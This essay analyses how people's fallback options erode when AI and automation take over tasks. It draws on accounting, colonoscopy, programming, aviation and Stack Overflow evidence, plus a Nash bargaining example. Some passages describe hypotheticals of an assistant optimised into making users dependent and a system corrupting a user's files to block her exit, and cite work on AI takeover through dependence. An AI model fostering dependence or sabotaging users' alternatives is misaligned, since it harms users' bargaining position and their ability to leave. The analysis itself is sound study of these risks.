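# Deliberate degradation and incidental erosion of human fallback options

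## What a fallback option is and how it can be lost

A fallback option is the best a person or group could do if they stopped using an AI system or rejected what it proposed. Fallback options affect the terms on which people deal with the system and the company behind it. For example, a firm that could go back to doing its own accounts can refuse a price rise that it would otherwise probably pay. Fallback options can weaken without anyone intending it, because people stop practising the old way of working or rival services close, or because somebody deliberately makes them worse.

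An office can get stuck with an automated accounting system in different ways. The system may do the accounts well for years while the staff forget how to do them by hand. This is incidental erosion, the decline of a fallback option as a by-product of people using something else. In another office, the staff may remember how to do the accounts by hand, but the system corrupts the files they would need to move to another product. This is deliberate degradation if somebody built the system to corrupt those files so that leaving would be harder.

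Both offices have real-life counterparts, though these used older software than today's language models. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, given the pseudonym AccComp. In 2008 the firm brought in a program for fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. Companies have to report how much value these assets lose, often one way in their accounts and another way for tax. The program calculated this depreciation and produced reports that looked just like the tax office's own form. In 2015 managers dropped it because they wanted everything on one central system, but the replacement had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants went back to spreadsheets and found they no longer knew how to do the job.

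The explanation for this comes from 25 interviews, most of them at the firm. Fixed-asset work is tedious, and the program relieved the tedium immediately, while practice does so only slowly. Once the accountants trusted the program, they stopped following what it did, stopped keeping up with the tax rules, and sent its reports to the tax agency without checking them. Each of these habits eroded their skill, which would have made the manual work harder and made them more dependent on the program. Two of them had joined at about the time the program arrived and never learned the finer points, so some of the skill AccComp lacked in 2015 had never been built up, and nobody had reason to notice while the program was running.

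Nobody appears to have set out to cause this loss. The program could display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened them. Its maker offered training, during which one accountant recalled tuning out. AccComp had also made one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge current, but that accountant left soon after the managers' decision. The study covers a single firm and relies on people's memories of how they used to work, so it is better evidence of how such a loss can happen than of how often it does.

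The nearest counterpart to the second office is the criminal case of David Tinley, a contractor who designed programs for Siemens at a site in Monroeville, Pennsylvania. *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2019) reports that between about 2014 and May 2016 he hid logic bombs, code that made the programs malfunction after a certain date. Siemens did not know why the programs kept failing and needed Tinley to repair them. *Siemens Contractor Jailed for Planting Logic Bombs* (Infosecurity Magazine) adds that they were spreadsheets for managing orders, and that the scheme came to light when Tinley was out of town and had to give Siemens staff a password that unlocked them. He pleaded guilty, repaid $42,000 that Siemens had spent on his repairs, and received six months in prison and a $7,500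 fine. The logic bombs had taken away Siemens's fallback, which was to run its own spreadsheets without calling Tinley.

The word "deskilling" is used in two senses. The one that matters for fallback options is the unintended loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. Some writers on labour, following Harry Braverman, use the word for a deliberate strategy in which managers shift work to less skilled and cheaper people to gain control and save money. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use the term "skill erosion" to avoid this ambiguity.

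### Ana, Ben and the provider

Some terms from bargaining theory help describe the harm of losing a fallback option. A principal is a person or organisation that an AI system acts for, and one system may have several. The provider is the company that builds or runs the system and profits from its use. The disagreement point is the list of payoffs the parties get if they fail to agree, and each principal's payoff in that list is the value of their fallback option. A participation constraint requires an arrangement to leave each principal at least as well off as their fallback would. Economists also call this individual rationality.

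In a made-up example, Ana and Ben run two small businesses that share an AI bookkeeping system. If they reach a deal with the provider, the arrangement is worth 100 a year, which the three must divide. Without a deal, Ana can make 40 on her own, Ben can make 20, and the provider makes nothing. The disagreement point is therefore 40, 20 and 0.

The mathematician John Nash gave the best-known answer to how much each person should expect from a deal. In *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), he considered two people who could both gain from a deal and set four conditions for a reasonable outcome. They should not settle on one deal if another would suit both of them better. If deals they would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice should stay the same. If their positions are exactly symmetrical, they should gain equally. Finally, the outcome should not depend on the scale on which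 each person measures satisfaction.

Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two people's gains. Each person's gain is what they would get from the deal minus what they would get without one. The deal chosen this way is called the Nash bargaining solution.

Nash's proof covers two people. The same rule applies to three if the 100 exists only when all three sign, so that no two of them can make a side deal. The fallbacks of Ana, Ben and the provider add up to 60, which leaves 40 to share. An equal split gives each a gain of 13.3, and the product of the three gains is about 2,370. An unequal split gives a smaller product; gains of 20, 10 and 10, for example, multiply to 2,000. Ana therefore gets 53.3 (her fallback of 40 plus 13.3), Ben gets 33.3 and the provider gets 13.3. This agrees with Nash's remark that bargainers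 who can settle up in money each end with the same money profit.

If Ana's and Ben's fallbacks both fall to 0, the whole 100 is left to divide, and each party gets 33.3. The table also shows what happens if only Ana loses hers.

| Situation | Ana gets | Ben gets | Provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks are 40, 20 and 0 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| Only Ana's fallback falls to 0 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
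| Ana's and Ben's fallbacks both fall to 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

When both fallbacks are gone, Ana is 20 worse off than at the start and gets less than the 40 she could once have made alone. The provider is 20 better off without having improved its product. With three parties, when one party's fallback falls by one unit, that party's share of the deal falls by two thirds of a unit and the other two shares each rise by a third. Ben ends where he began because his own loss of 20 lowers his share by 13.3 and Ana's loss of 40 raises it by 13.3.

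The participation constraint holds throughout. Nobody in the bottom row gets less than their fallback, because Ana's and Ben's fallbacks are now worth nothing. Ana even appears to have done well if the arrangement is judged by how much each person gets above their fallback, since her margin has grown from 13.3 to 33.3. Some amendments to the rule try to fix this, for instance by measuring from an earlier fallback.

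The table also doesn't show why the fallbacks fell. The split is the same whether Ana forgot how to keep books or the provider corrupted her files.

### What the bargaining model leaves out

Part of the reason is that Nash assumes, on his first page, that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Under that assumption, each party's fallback is already settled when bargaining begins. A provider that corrupts Ana's files violates the assumption. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends his treatment to situations involving threats, where the disagreement point depends partly on what the parties can do to each other.

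Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this body of theory to humanity's dealings with AI far more capable than people. The paper distinguishes the disagreement point from the no-interaction baseline, which is how each party would fare if the other were absent. (A baseline is the situation against which one measures a loss, and there may be several candidates.) Bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, and the theory does not tie that to what the party had before the two met. An agreement can therefore be peaceful and acceptable to everyone and still leave the weaker side worse off than if there had never been an AI.

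In Mohseni's model, people who had a payoff of *b* before AI get (1 − δ)*b* if bargaining fails, where δ is the fraction they have lost. If the 40 is what Ana made before the bookkeeping system existed, her δ has gone from 0 to 1. Mohseni says explicitly that a positive δ does not require a war. An AI that can outbid people for land, energy and materials lowers what they would keep if bargaining failed, much as fighting would. The model uses δ for both kinds of loss. That is reasonable when the purpose is to find out who ends up with how much, but it means the model does not distinguish an attack from a by-product.

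The equal split may also give Ana more than she would get in practice. Nash assumed that the parties were equally skilled at bargaining, and a small business facing a software company may not be. Mohseni uses a version of the solution that gives more weight to the party with more bargaining power. If the provider held practically all of that power, Ana and Ben would get barely more than their fallbacks. At the start, Ana would get about 40, Ben about 20 and the provider about 40. After the collapse, the provider would get nearly 100, and Ana and Ben almost nothing. Mohseni's model gives a similar result for people and AI. If the AI doesn't care about human welfare, then as its bargaining power approaches the maximum, people get the larger of their disagreement payoff and the minimum that keeps them supplying what the AI needs. A fallback is therefore worth most to people who have little else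 to bargain with.

There is some reason to distrust the exact figures. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) does not assume that AI agents will settle on a cooperative bargaining solution such as Nash's. In its model, two agents each announce a demand and what they will do if talks fail, which can range from leaving the disputed resource alone to starting a conflict. Either agent may have committed itself beforehand, say to accept no less than half. If their demands are incompatible, they get no deal, and both do what they said they would do in that case. Ana's 33.3 is therefore a poor forecast of what a real Ana would get. The example still illustrates the direction in which a lost fallback pushes the terms, which does not depend on an exactly equal split.

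People may also be wrong about their own fallbacks. AccComp's managers realised how heavily their accountants had come to rely on the program only after deciding to remove it. If Ana made the same mistake, she would keep bargaining as if she still had her 40, and might keep getting good terms for a while if the provider believed it too. Siemens, by contrast, knew that its spreadsheets kept failing but did not know that the man it was paying to repair them was causing the failures.

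### Cause, gain and aim

One cannot tell these cases apart by their payoffs, so one has to ask what caused the decline, who gained from it, and whether anyone intended it.

The causes of a loss are the acts or events without which the fallback would have held up, and there may be several. At AccComp the cause was seven years without practice. The managers' decision to drop the program exposed the loss and made it expensive, but the skills had gone by then. Someone who gains from a system does not necessarily gain from the loss of the alternative. AccComp saved a great deal of time by automating its fixed-asset work, and it would have saved most of that time even if its accountants had kept in practice. The question of aim is whether anyone chose an act because it would make the fallback worse. Knowing that the fallback might get worse is a weaker condition, and how much the difference should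 count in morals or law is a separate question.

In Tinley's case, all three answers are the same person. He wrote the code that caused the failures, was paid for the repairs, and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, did it so that Siemens would hire him again. At AccComp, the firm's own habits caused the loss, nobody intended it, and it is difficult to find anyone who gained from the forgetting itself. Even the maker of the program lost the account.

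Cause, gain and aim can also combine in other ways. In the middle row of the table, Ben is 13.3 better off because Ana has lost her fallback, though he did not cause the loss and may not know about it. Gain is therefore a reason to look more closely at someone, but it is weak evidence that they caused or intended the loss. A provider might ruin its customers' export files through a careless update and lose business as a result. It would have caused the loss without intending it or gaining from it. A provider might also plan to lock in an office whose staff had already forgotten how to work by hand. It would intend the dependence, but its plan would have caused little of it.

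The combination that matters most for AI is incentive without intention, in which the gain helps to produce the decline although no one aims at it. Suppose a company tries out two versions of its assistant every month and keeps the one that more people come back to. Some versions bring people back because they are more useful, and others because people who rely on them get worse at doing the work alone. The company counts return visits but doesn't know why people return, so it keeps versions of both sorts. After enough rounds, the assistant may be rather good at making people dependent, though no engineer proposed that and no document mentions it.

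The company with the monthly trials did not aim to create dependence, but its case still differs from incidental erosion. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the decline would have happened if nobody had stood to profit from it. AccComp's accountants would have forgotten their fixed-asset work whatever the software company earned. In the monthly trials, the pressure towards dependence would disappear if the company stopped choosing versions by return visits. Tinley's logic bombs would also have had no point without the repair fees. The monthly trials therefore need their own category, because they resemble Tinley's scheme on the profit test but AccComp's case in having no harmful aim.

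Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point on a much larger scale in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that AI could do great harm without being hostile, for example through badly specified objectives or unsafe incentives in institutions. They also describe how people could gradually hand over more decisions and become dependent, until they have no realistic way back. In their view, delegation alone does not cause this, because people may still have "replacement options" and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Those replacement options are fallback options for a whole society. The argument is conceptual, and it shows that this kind of harm does not require ill will, but not that the harm is already happening.

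Mohseni treats a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states. Treating aims the same way mostly avoids the question of whether an AI system can itself aim at anything. If a system corrupts Ana's files, someone can run it again in a setting where she has no use for those files and see whether it still corrupts them. If it stops, it probably corrupted them because of the effect on her fallback. With a company, the evidence is more likely to be memos and testimony, and whether the degradation is deliberate can change over time. Suppose an analyst at the firm with the monthly trials works out why people keep returning, and her managers then keep that version because it makes people dependent. The degradation is deliberate from then on, even though the software hasn't changed. If the managers read her analysis and carry on as before, it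 is much less clear whether to call it deliberate.

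## Doctors, programmers and pilots who lose practice

Loss of skill is better documented in colonoscopy than at AccComp, where the evidence is accountants' memories. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

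AI systems can analyse the video during a colonoscopy and mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors worked without such a system after getting used to one. Four Polish centres had introduced an Olympus system in late November and December 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the system on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

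Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the AI system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system arrived, because the doctors were still getting used to it. That left 795 examinations from before and 648 from after, done by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had on average nearly 28 years of experience.

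Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in roughly 39 people in whom they would have found one before. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

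The two sets of patients may not have been comparable. The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so the effect of anything else that changed that winter could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take patients off their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The later patients were a little younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall in the detection rate after adjusting for age and sex. They could not adjust for how rushed the doctors were, and they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients.

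Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a few unusually good months are followed by ordinary ones.

On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI, even though such systems raised detection by about eight percentage points in randomised trials elsewhere. If the later patients simply had fewer adenomas to find, that would lower the later rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in those trials had got worse on the days without it, and the Polish numbers fit either explanation.

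### Attempts to check the Polish result

Other researchers have so far added little direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the one discussed above, that directly showed clinicians doing worse without AI after getting used to it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, calls the evidence inconsistent because a prospective trial found neither improvement nor decline in doctors' skill.

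The trial is probably *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which used the Norwegian national endoscopy registry's measure of how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. If so, the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Doctors who had started to overlook only the smallest growths would do worse on the Polish measure but about the same on the Norwegian one. This explanation would also fit the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland, though nobody appears to have tested it. For now, the Polish study is a reasonable ground for concern, but it can't reliably show how much skill doctors lose.

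### Programmers who never learned

The Polish doctors already had their skill before they worked with AI, but someone who starts a job with AI may never acquire it. Researchers can test this more cleanly by giving everyone something new to learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, set 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. The researchers randomly gave 26 of them an AI assistant that could write complete, correct code for both tasks if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

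The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the study. (Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, so one of the figures is slightly off.) The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to find them.

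Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
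| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, and they were quicker than most of the others. But these groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

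In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. The researchers gave stricter warnings in the next pilot, but about a quarter still used it. They moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings before the main trial. The participants were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning Trio, but an employer who tells staff to practise without their tools might have the same problem.

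A much larger study found a similar result in school mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Compared with students who never had a tutor based on GPT-4, those given a basic version scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. A version designed to guide students through the problems did less harm.

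AI can also build a skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports another randomised trial, in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI judged and coached them. They improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most of the qualities measured, which is a large effect. The participants in that trial had to do the practising themselves, whereas the basic mathematics tutor would do the problem for anyone who asked.

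*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for the same difference outside the laboratory, in the records of 10,419 people who practised on the programming contest site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. The paper identifies a pattern in their practice that it links to AI use. Ordinary users who showed the pattern more strongly tended to gain skill more slowly. Among people who had reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where AI is banned, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern tended to do better without AI. The paper attributes this difference to the contest letting in people who use AI to support their practice and keeping out those who use it to avoid practising. The records can't show that AI caused either result, because nobody assigned these people to one way of working or the other.

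### Ten minutes with an assistant

A person can keep a skill and still become less willing to use it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12, and it gave the answer to anyone who typed "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone.

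People who had had the AI solved 57% of those last problems, against 74% for the others, and skipped 20%, against 11%. This comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right, and the AI could help weak participants reach that threshold. In the second experiment, they therefore tested everybody before introducing the AI. The gap in correct answers was smaller (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had had the AI answered 76% of the questions correctly, against 89% for the others, and skipped 8%, against 1%.

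The drop in correct answers thus appeared three times, and the rise in giving up appeared clearly twice. Participants had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on their answers and there was no penalty for skipping. People might try harder at a task that matters to them, such as their own tax return. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They skipped more problems than those who had asked for hints (13% against 5%), but here too people had chosen how to use it.

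The people without AI had done a dozen problems as a warm-up, and many of those with AI had not. This may explain much of the gap in correct answers, since adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people skipped problems. Once people have seen an AI finish a task in seconds, doing it by hand feels slower than it used to. People who never struggle through a problem also don't find out that they could have solved it. Either would weaken a fallback, because someone who no longer believes they can manage alone is likely to accept worse terms, even if they are wrong. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after the AI was removed, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

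### How reliance grows

Ana's bookkeeping can illustrate how these effects might build on one another. Suppose she can do a month's books by hand in two days, and the AI system does them in ten minutes. She uses the system for everything except a few awkward jobs, so she practises less. A year later, the same books would take her four days, and she would make mistakes. The awkward jobs now take longer too, so she gives them to the system as well and practises even less. Each decision makes sense when she makes it, but her fallback, worth 40 a year at the start, keeps losing value without the provider doing anything except selling her a good product.

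Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found a circle of this kind at AccComp, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described the idea in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave a human operator to watch the process and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and the operator now has to do it without the daily practice that used to keep them good at it. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators would get the least practice. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time on each shift, or giving them a simulator.

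The Polish study fits this account only loosely. The doctors still examined patients without AI on days when it was off, and the analysis contains 648 such examinations from the later period, down from 795 in the earlier one, a drop of less than a fifth. If the AI did make the doctors worse, lack of practice seems unlikely to have been the main reason. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the system and were less motivated and focused without it.

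### Whether the skill comes back

A doctor whose attention has slipped might recover within days of being told about it, while one who has forgotten how to recognise an adenoma would have to relearn the skill. The available experiments can't tell these cases apart because they did not follow people after the AI was permanently removed. The Polish centres were still using their system when the study ended, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz only once.

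*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that human ability does not return by itself when an organisation switches off an AI system, contrary to what organisations assume. By then the organisation may be short of skilled staff, and those who remain may have lost confidence in their own judgement. The argument is plausible, but it rests on earlier research into automation, including AccComp, and on reasoning about how institutions work. One of Frimpong's examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women, but he acknowledges that no independent account shows whether the tool affected the recruiters' judgement.

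Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s that people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, which is some reason for optimism about lost skills. People who never acquired a skill don't have this advantage. Some medical researchers now call failing to acquire a skill in the first place "never-skilling", and the two newcomers at AccComp are an example. It is easy to overlook because nobody's performance falls.

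Never-skilling may also leave a whole profession without a fallback once its experienced members retire, even if everyone who remains is willing to practise. Until then, the experienced members can teach the others. Bainbridge pointed out that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

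### Pilots and required practice

Airline pilots have left most of each flight to automation for decades, so aviation faced this problem long before medicine did. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, flying by hand, let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators noted that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, so in that respect the accident was closer to never-skilling than to the loss of a skill.

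Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation to test which skills fade (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). Even pilots who said they rarely practised could mostly still read the instruments and control the aircraft. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising a failed instrument. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

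Hand control may not be as durable as that suggests. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator and found that recent practice mattered more than long experience. This puts long-haul pilots at a disadvantage because they get few landings. The study compared pilots with different jobs, so other differences between them may have contributed to the result. It still suggests that regular practice helps, and there is not yet similar evidence for colonoscopy.

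The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded with both advice and rules. In January 2013 it warned airlines that manual handling errors were increasing and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. It repeated the message in 2017. Its fullest guidance, a November 2022 advisory circular called *Flightpath Management*, recommends but does not require that airlines train pilots in manual flying and give them chances to do it on ordinary flights.

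A rule that the FAA adopted in 2013 and has enforced since 2019 requires airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator. They must train in slow flight, in flight with unreliable airspeed readings, and in instrument departures and arrivals. They must also practise recovering from stalls. The rule applies to every airline pilot, including those whose skills have not declined, and the FAA did not have to show that an aircraft maker or an airline was at fault before imposing it.

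Required practice has its own weak points. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand, and had not made sure that airlines' training covered it enough. Aviation also had unusual advantages, since it already had simulators, licences and regular tests, and its failures are hard to hide. No regulator makes a firm of accountants do a month's books by hand every year. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that medicine has "no established solution against deskilling right now".

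### Who caused it, who gained and who meant it

Several parties helped cause these losses, if the Polish decline was real. Clinics and airlines brought in the automation, and the people using it paid less attention or practised less. In the programmers' trial, people who handed their tasks to the assistant were mostly following the researchers' instruction to finish as fast as they could.

The gains come mainly from the tools rather than from doctors' loss of skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, where doctors with an AI device found more adenomas than doctors without one, whatever their level of skill. Patients benefit as long as the device is running. Its maker profits from the sale, and might profit again when the price is renegotiated if doctors have come to do worse without it.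 But the decline does not depend on that second profit, because doctors who become less attentive when using the device would presumably do so even if it were free. By the profit test, this is incidental erosion.

No evidence suggests that anyone intended the loss of skill. Some of the unfavourable findings came from people with ties to the providers. Mori and several of his co-authors had received fees from Olympus, and Anthropic publicised a trial that reflects poorly on a common way of using its own kind of product. This is weak evidence about what other companies intend or what these companies will do later.

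The parties now know more about the risk, though. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about deskilling in 2019, before the Polish centres had their system. Anthropic now has its own evidence that people who hand over a task learn less from it, and it points out that Claude and ChatGPT both offer modes meant to help users learn, which are optional. Liu and colleagues doubt that such features will help more than slightly while instant answers are always available. A provider that keeps instant answers as the default now has reason to expect that some beginners will learn less, but expecting this is still different from choosing the default in order to cause it.

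## Stack Overflow and the departure of contributors

The doctors in the Polish study risked losing a skill of their own, but people who keep their skills can still lose a fallback if the people it depends on leave. For years, programmers who got stuck turned to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The number of new questions posted there has dropped to a tiny fraction of what it was when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

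Volunteers answer the questions. Other users vote on their answers, good answers earn reputation points, and a strong record on the site can help someone get a job. Questions and answers stay online, so most people with a common problem can find the solution through a search engine without posting a question.

People ask questions where they expect a quick answer, and volunteers answer where others will read them. When a programmer takes a problem to a chatbot instead, nobody else can read the exchange, and the volunteers have slightly fewer questions to answer and a slightly smaller audience. Some of them stop contributing, questions wait longer for a reply, and more people try the chatbot. Easy questions matter more than one might expect because they bring in traffic, as the researcher Sharma points out in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* Each person's switch therefore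 makes the fallback a little worse for everyone else, including people who have never used a chatbot.

### The first six months after ChatGPT

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) provides an early measurement of the decline. It covers weekly posts (questions and answers) from January 2022 to May 2023 on Stack Overflow and four similar sites. Two of the four were about mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT did badly at the time. Users of the other two, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, could not officially get ChatGPT.

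The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the other four sites from the change on Stack Overflow over the same weeks after ChatGPT's release. Anything that affected all five sites equally, such as a holiday, cancels out. By this measure, posts were down 15% on average over the six months, and about 25% by the end of April 2023. Questions alone were down 10% on average, though the evidence for that figure is weaker. In raw numbers, Stack Overflow went from about 60,000 posts a week to 40,000 in half a year, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at its earlier rate of decline.

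Posting fell by only about 8% among first-time posters, but by more than a fifth among people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts. The most experienced users reduced their answers more than their questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering had become less rewarding because fewer people were there to notice. If so, departures were already causing further departures, although the study did not test this directly.

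Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too. But the figure could also be too high. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that a comparison with other websites can't separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, for instance on law or computer trouble, with 90 Reddit hobby communities. Posting in the advice communities did not fall in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and the results rule out a drop of more than 3.4%.

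Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They found that different types of community were already drifting apart, at rates comparable to the published estimates of ChatGPT's effect. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact 25% figure. However, they measured this drift on Reddit, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that Stack Overflow and its comparison sites moved in similar ways before ChatGPT's release. Their result also held when they allowed for each site's own trend.

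### What is left of the site

Drift of that size cannot account for what happened afterwards. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

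The number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. The site received 1,442 in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, its busiest month. These counts exclude questions that users or moderators have since deleted, which can be a large share. The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company* puts the December 2025 count at fewer than 3,500 questions excluding deleted ones and just under 7,000 including them.

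Anyone can still read the archive's roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, so people with old problems have lost little. The loss falls mainly on people with new problems, such as a fault in a tool released last month, because few volunteers are left to work on them.

Stack Overflow has been losing hard questions as well as easy ones, though the hard ones more slowly. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions related to the programming language Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. But the total number of questions fell so much that, if these shares held for the whole site, it received about 17,000 advanced questions a month in 2022 and fewer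 than 2,000 in December 2025.

The company that runs Stack Overflow has fared better than the site. *The data licensing gold rush* (Institute of Economic Affairs, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 17% to $115 million in the year to March 2025, and credits deals with OpenAI and Google. It also sells a private version of its software to businesses. Prosus, a Dutch technology investor, bought the company for $1.8 billion in 2021 and had written off 68% of the price by March 2024, though it blamed the first write-downs on interest rates and the economy.

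In October 2026 a Stack Overflow executive wrote that reports of the site's death were exaggerated, in a post that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length. The executive acknowledged that 64% of respondents to the company's latest survey visited less often for simple questions, but argued that the public site is only one part of the business. Even if the business survives, that doesn't help a programmer who needs a stranger to answer a question.

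### How much of the decline is due to AI

The number of questions was falling well before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates a slow, steady decline from about June 2020 and notes growing criticism of the site's moderators from 2018. Moderators closed duplicates and off-topic posts quickly, and newcomers struggled to ask questions that stayed open. PPC Land cites a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score.

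Saturation may also have contributed. A site that already answers most common questions will receive fewer new questions, and moderators will close more of them as duplicates. A drop in new questions for this reason would be a sign of success, because people who find an answer in the archive don't need to ask.

The date of the peak depends partly on whether the count includes deleted questions. With them included, The Citizen puts the peak at around 300,000 questions a month at the start of the pandemic, not in 2014. People may therefore have been trying to ask more questions during years in which the surviving questions suggest decline. This makes saturation a less convincing explanation for those years and moderation a more important one, though users also delete their own questions.

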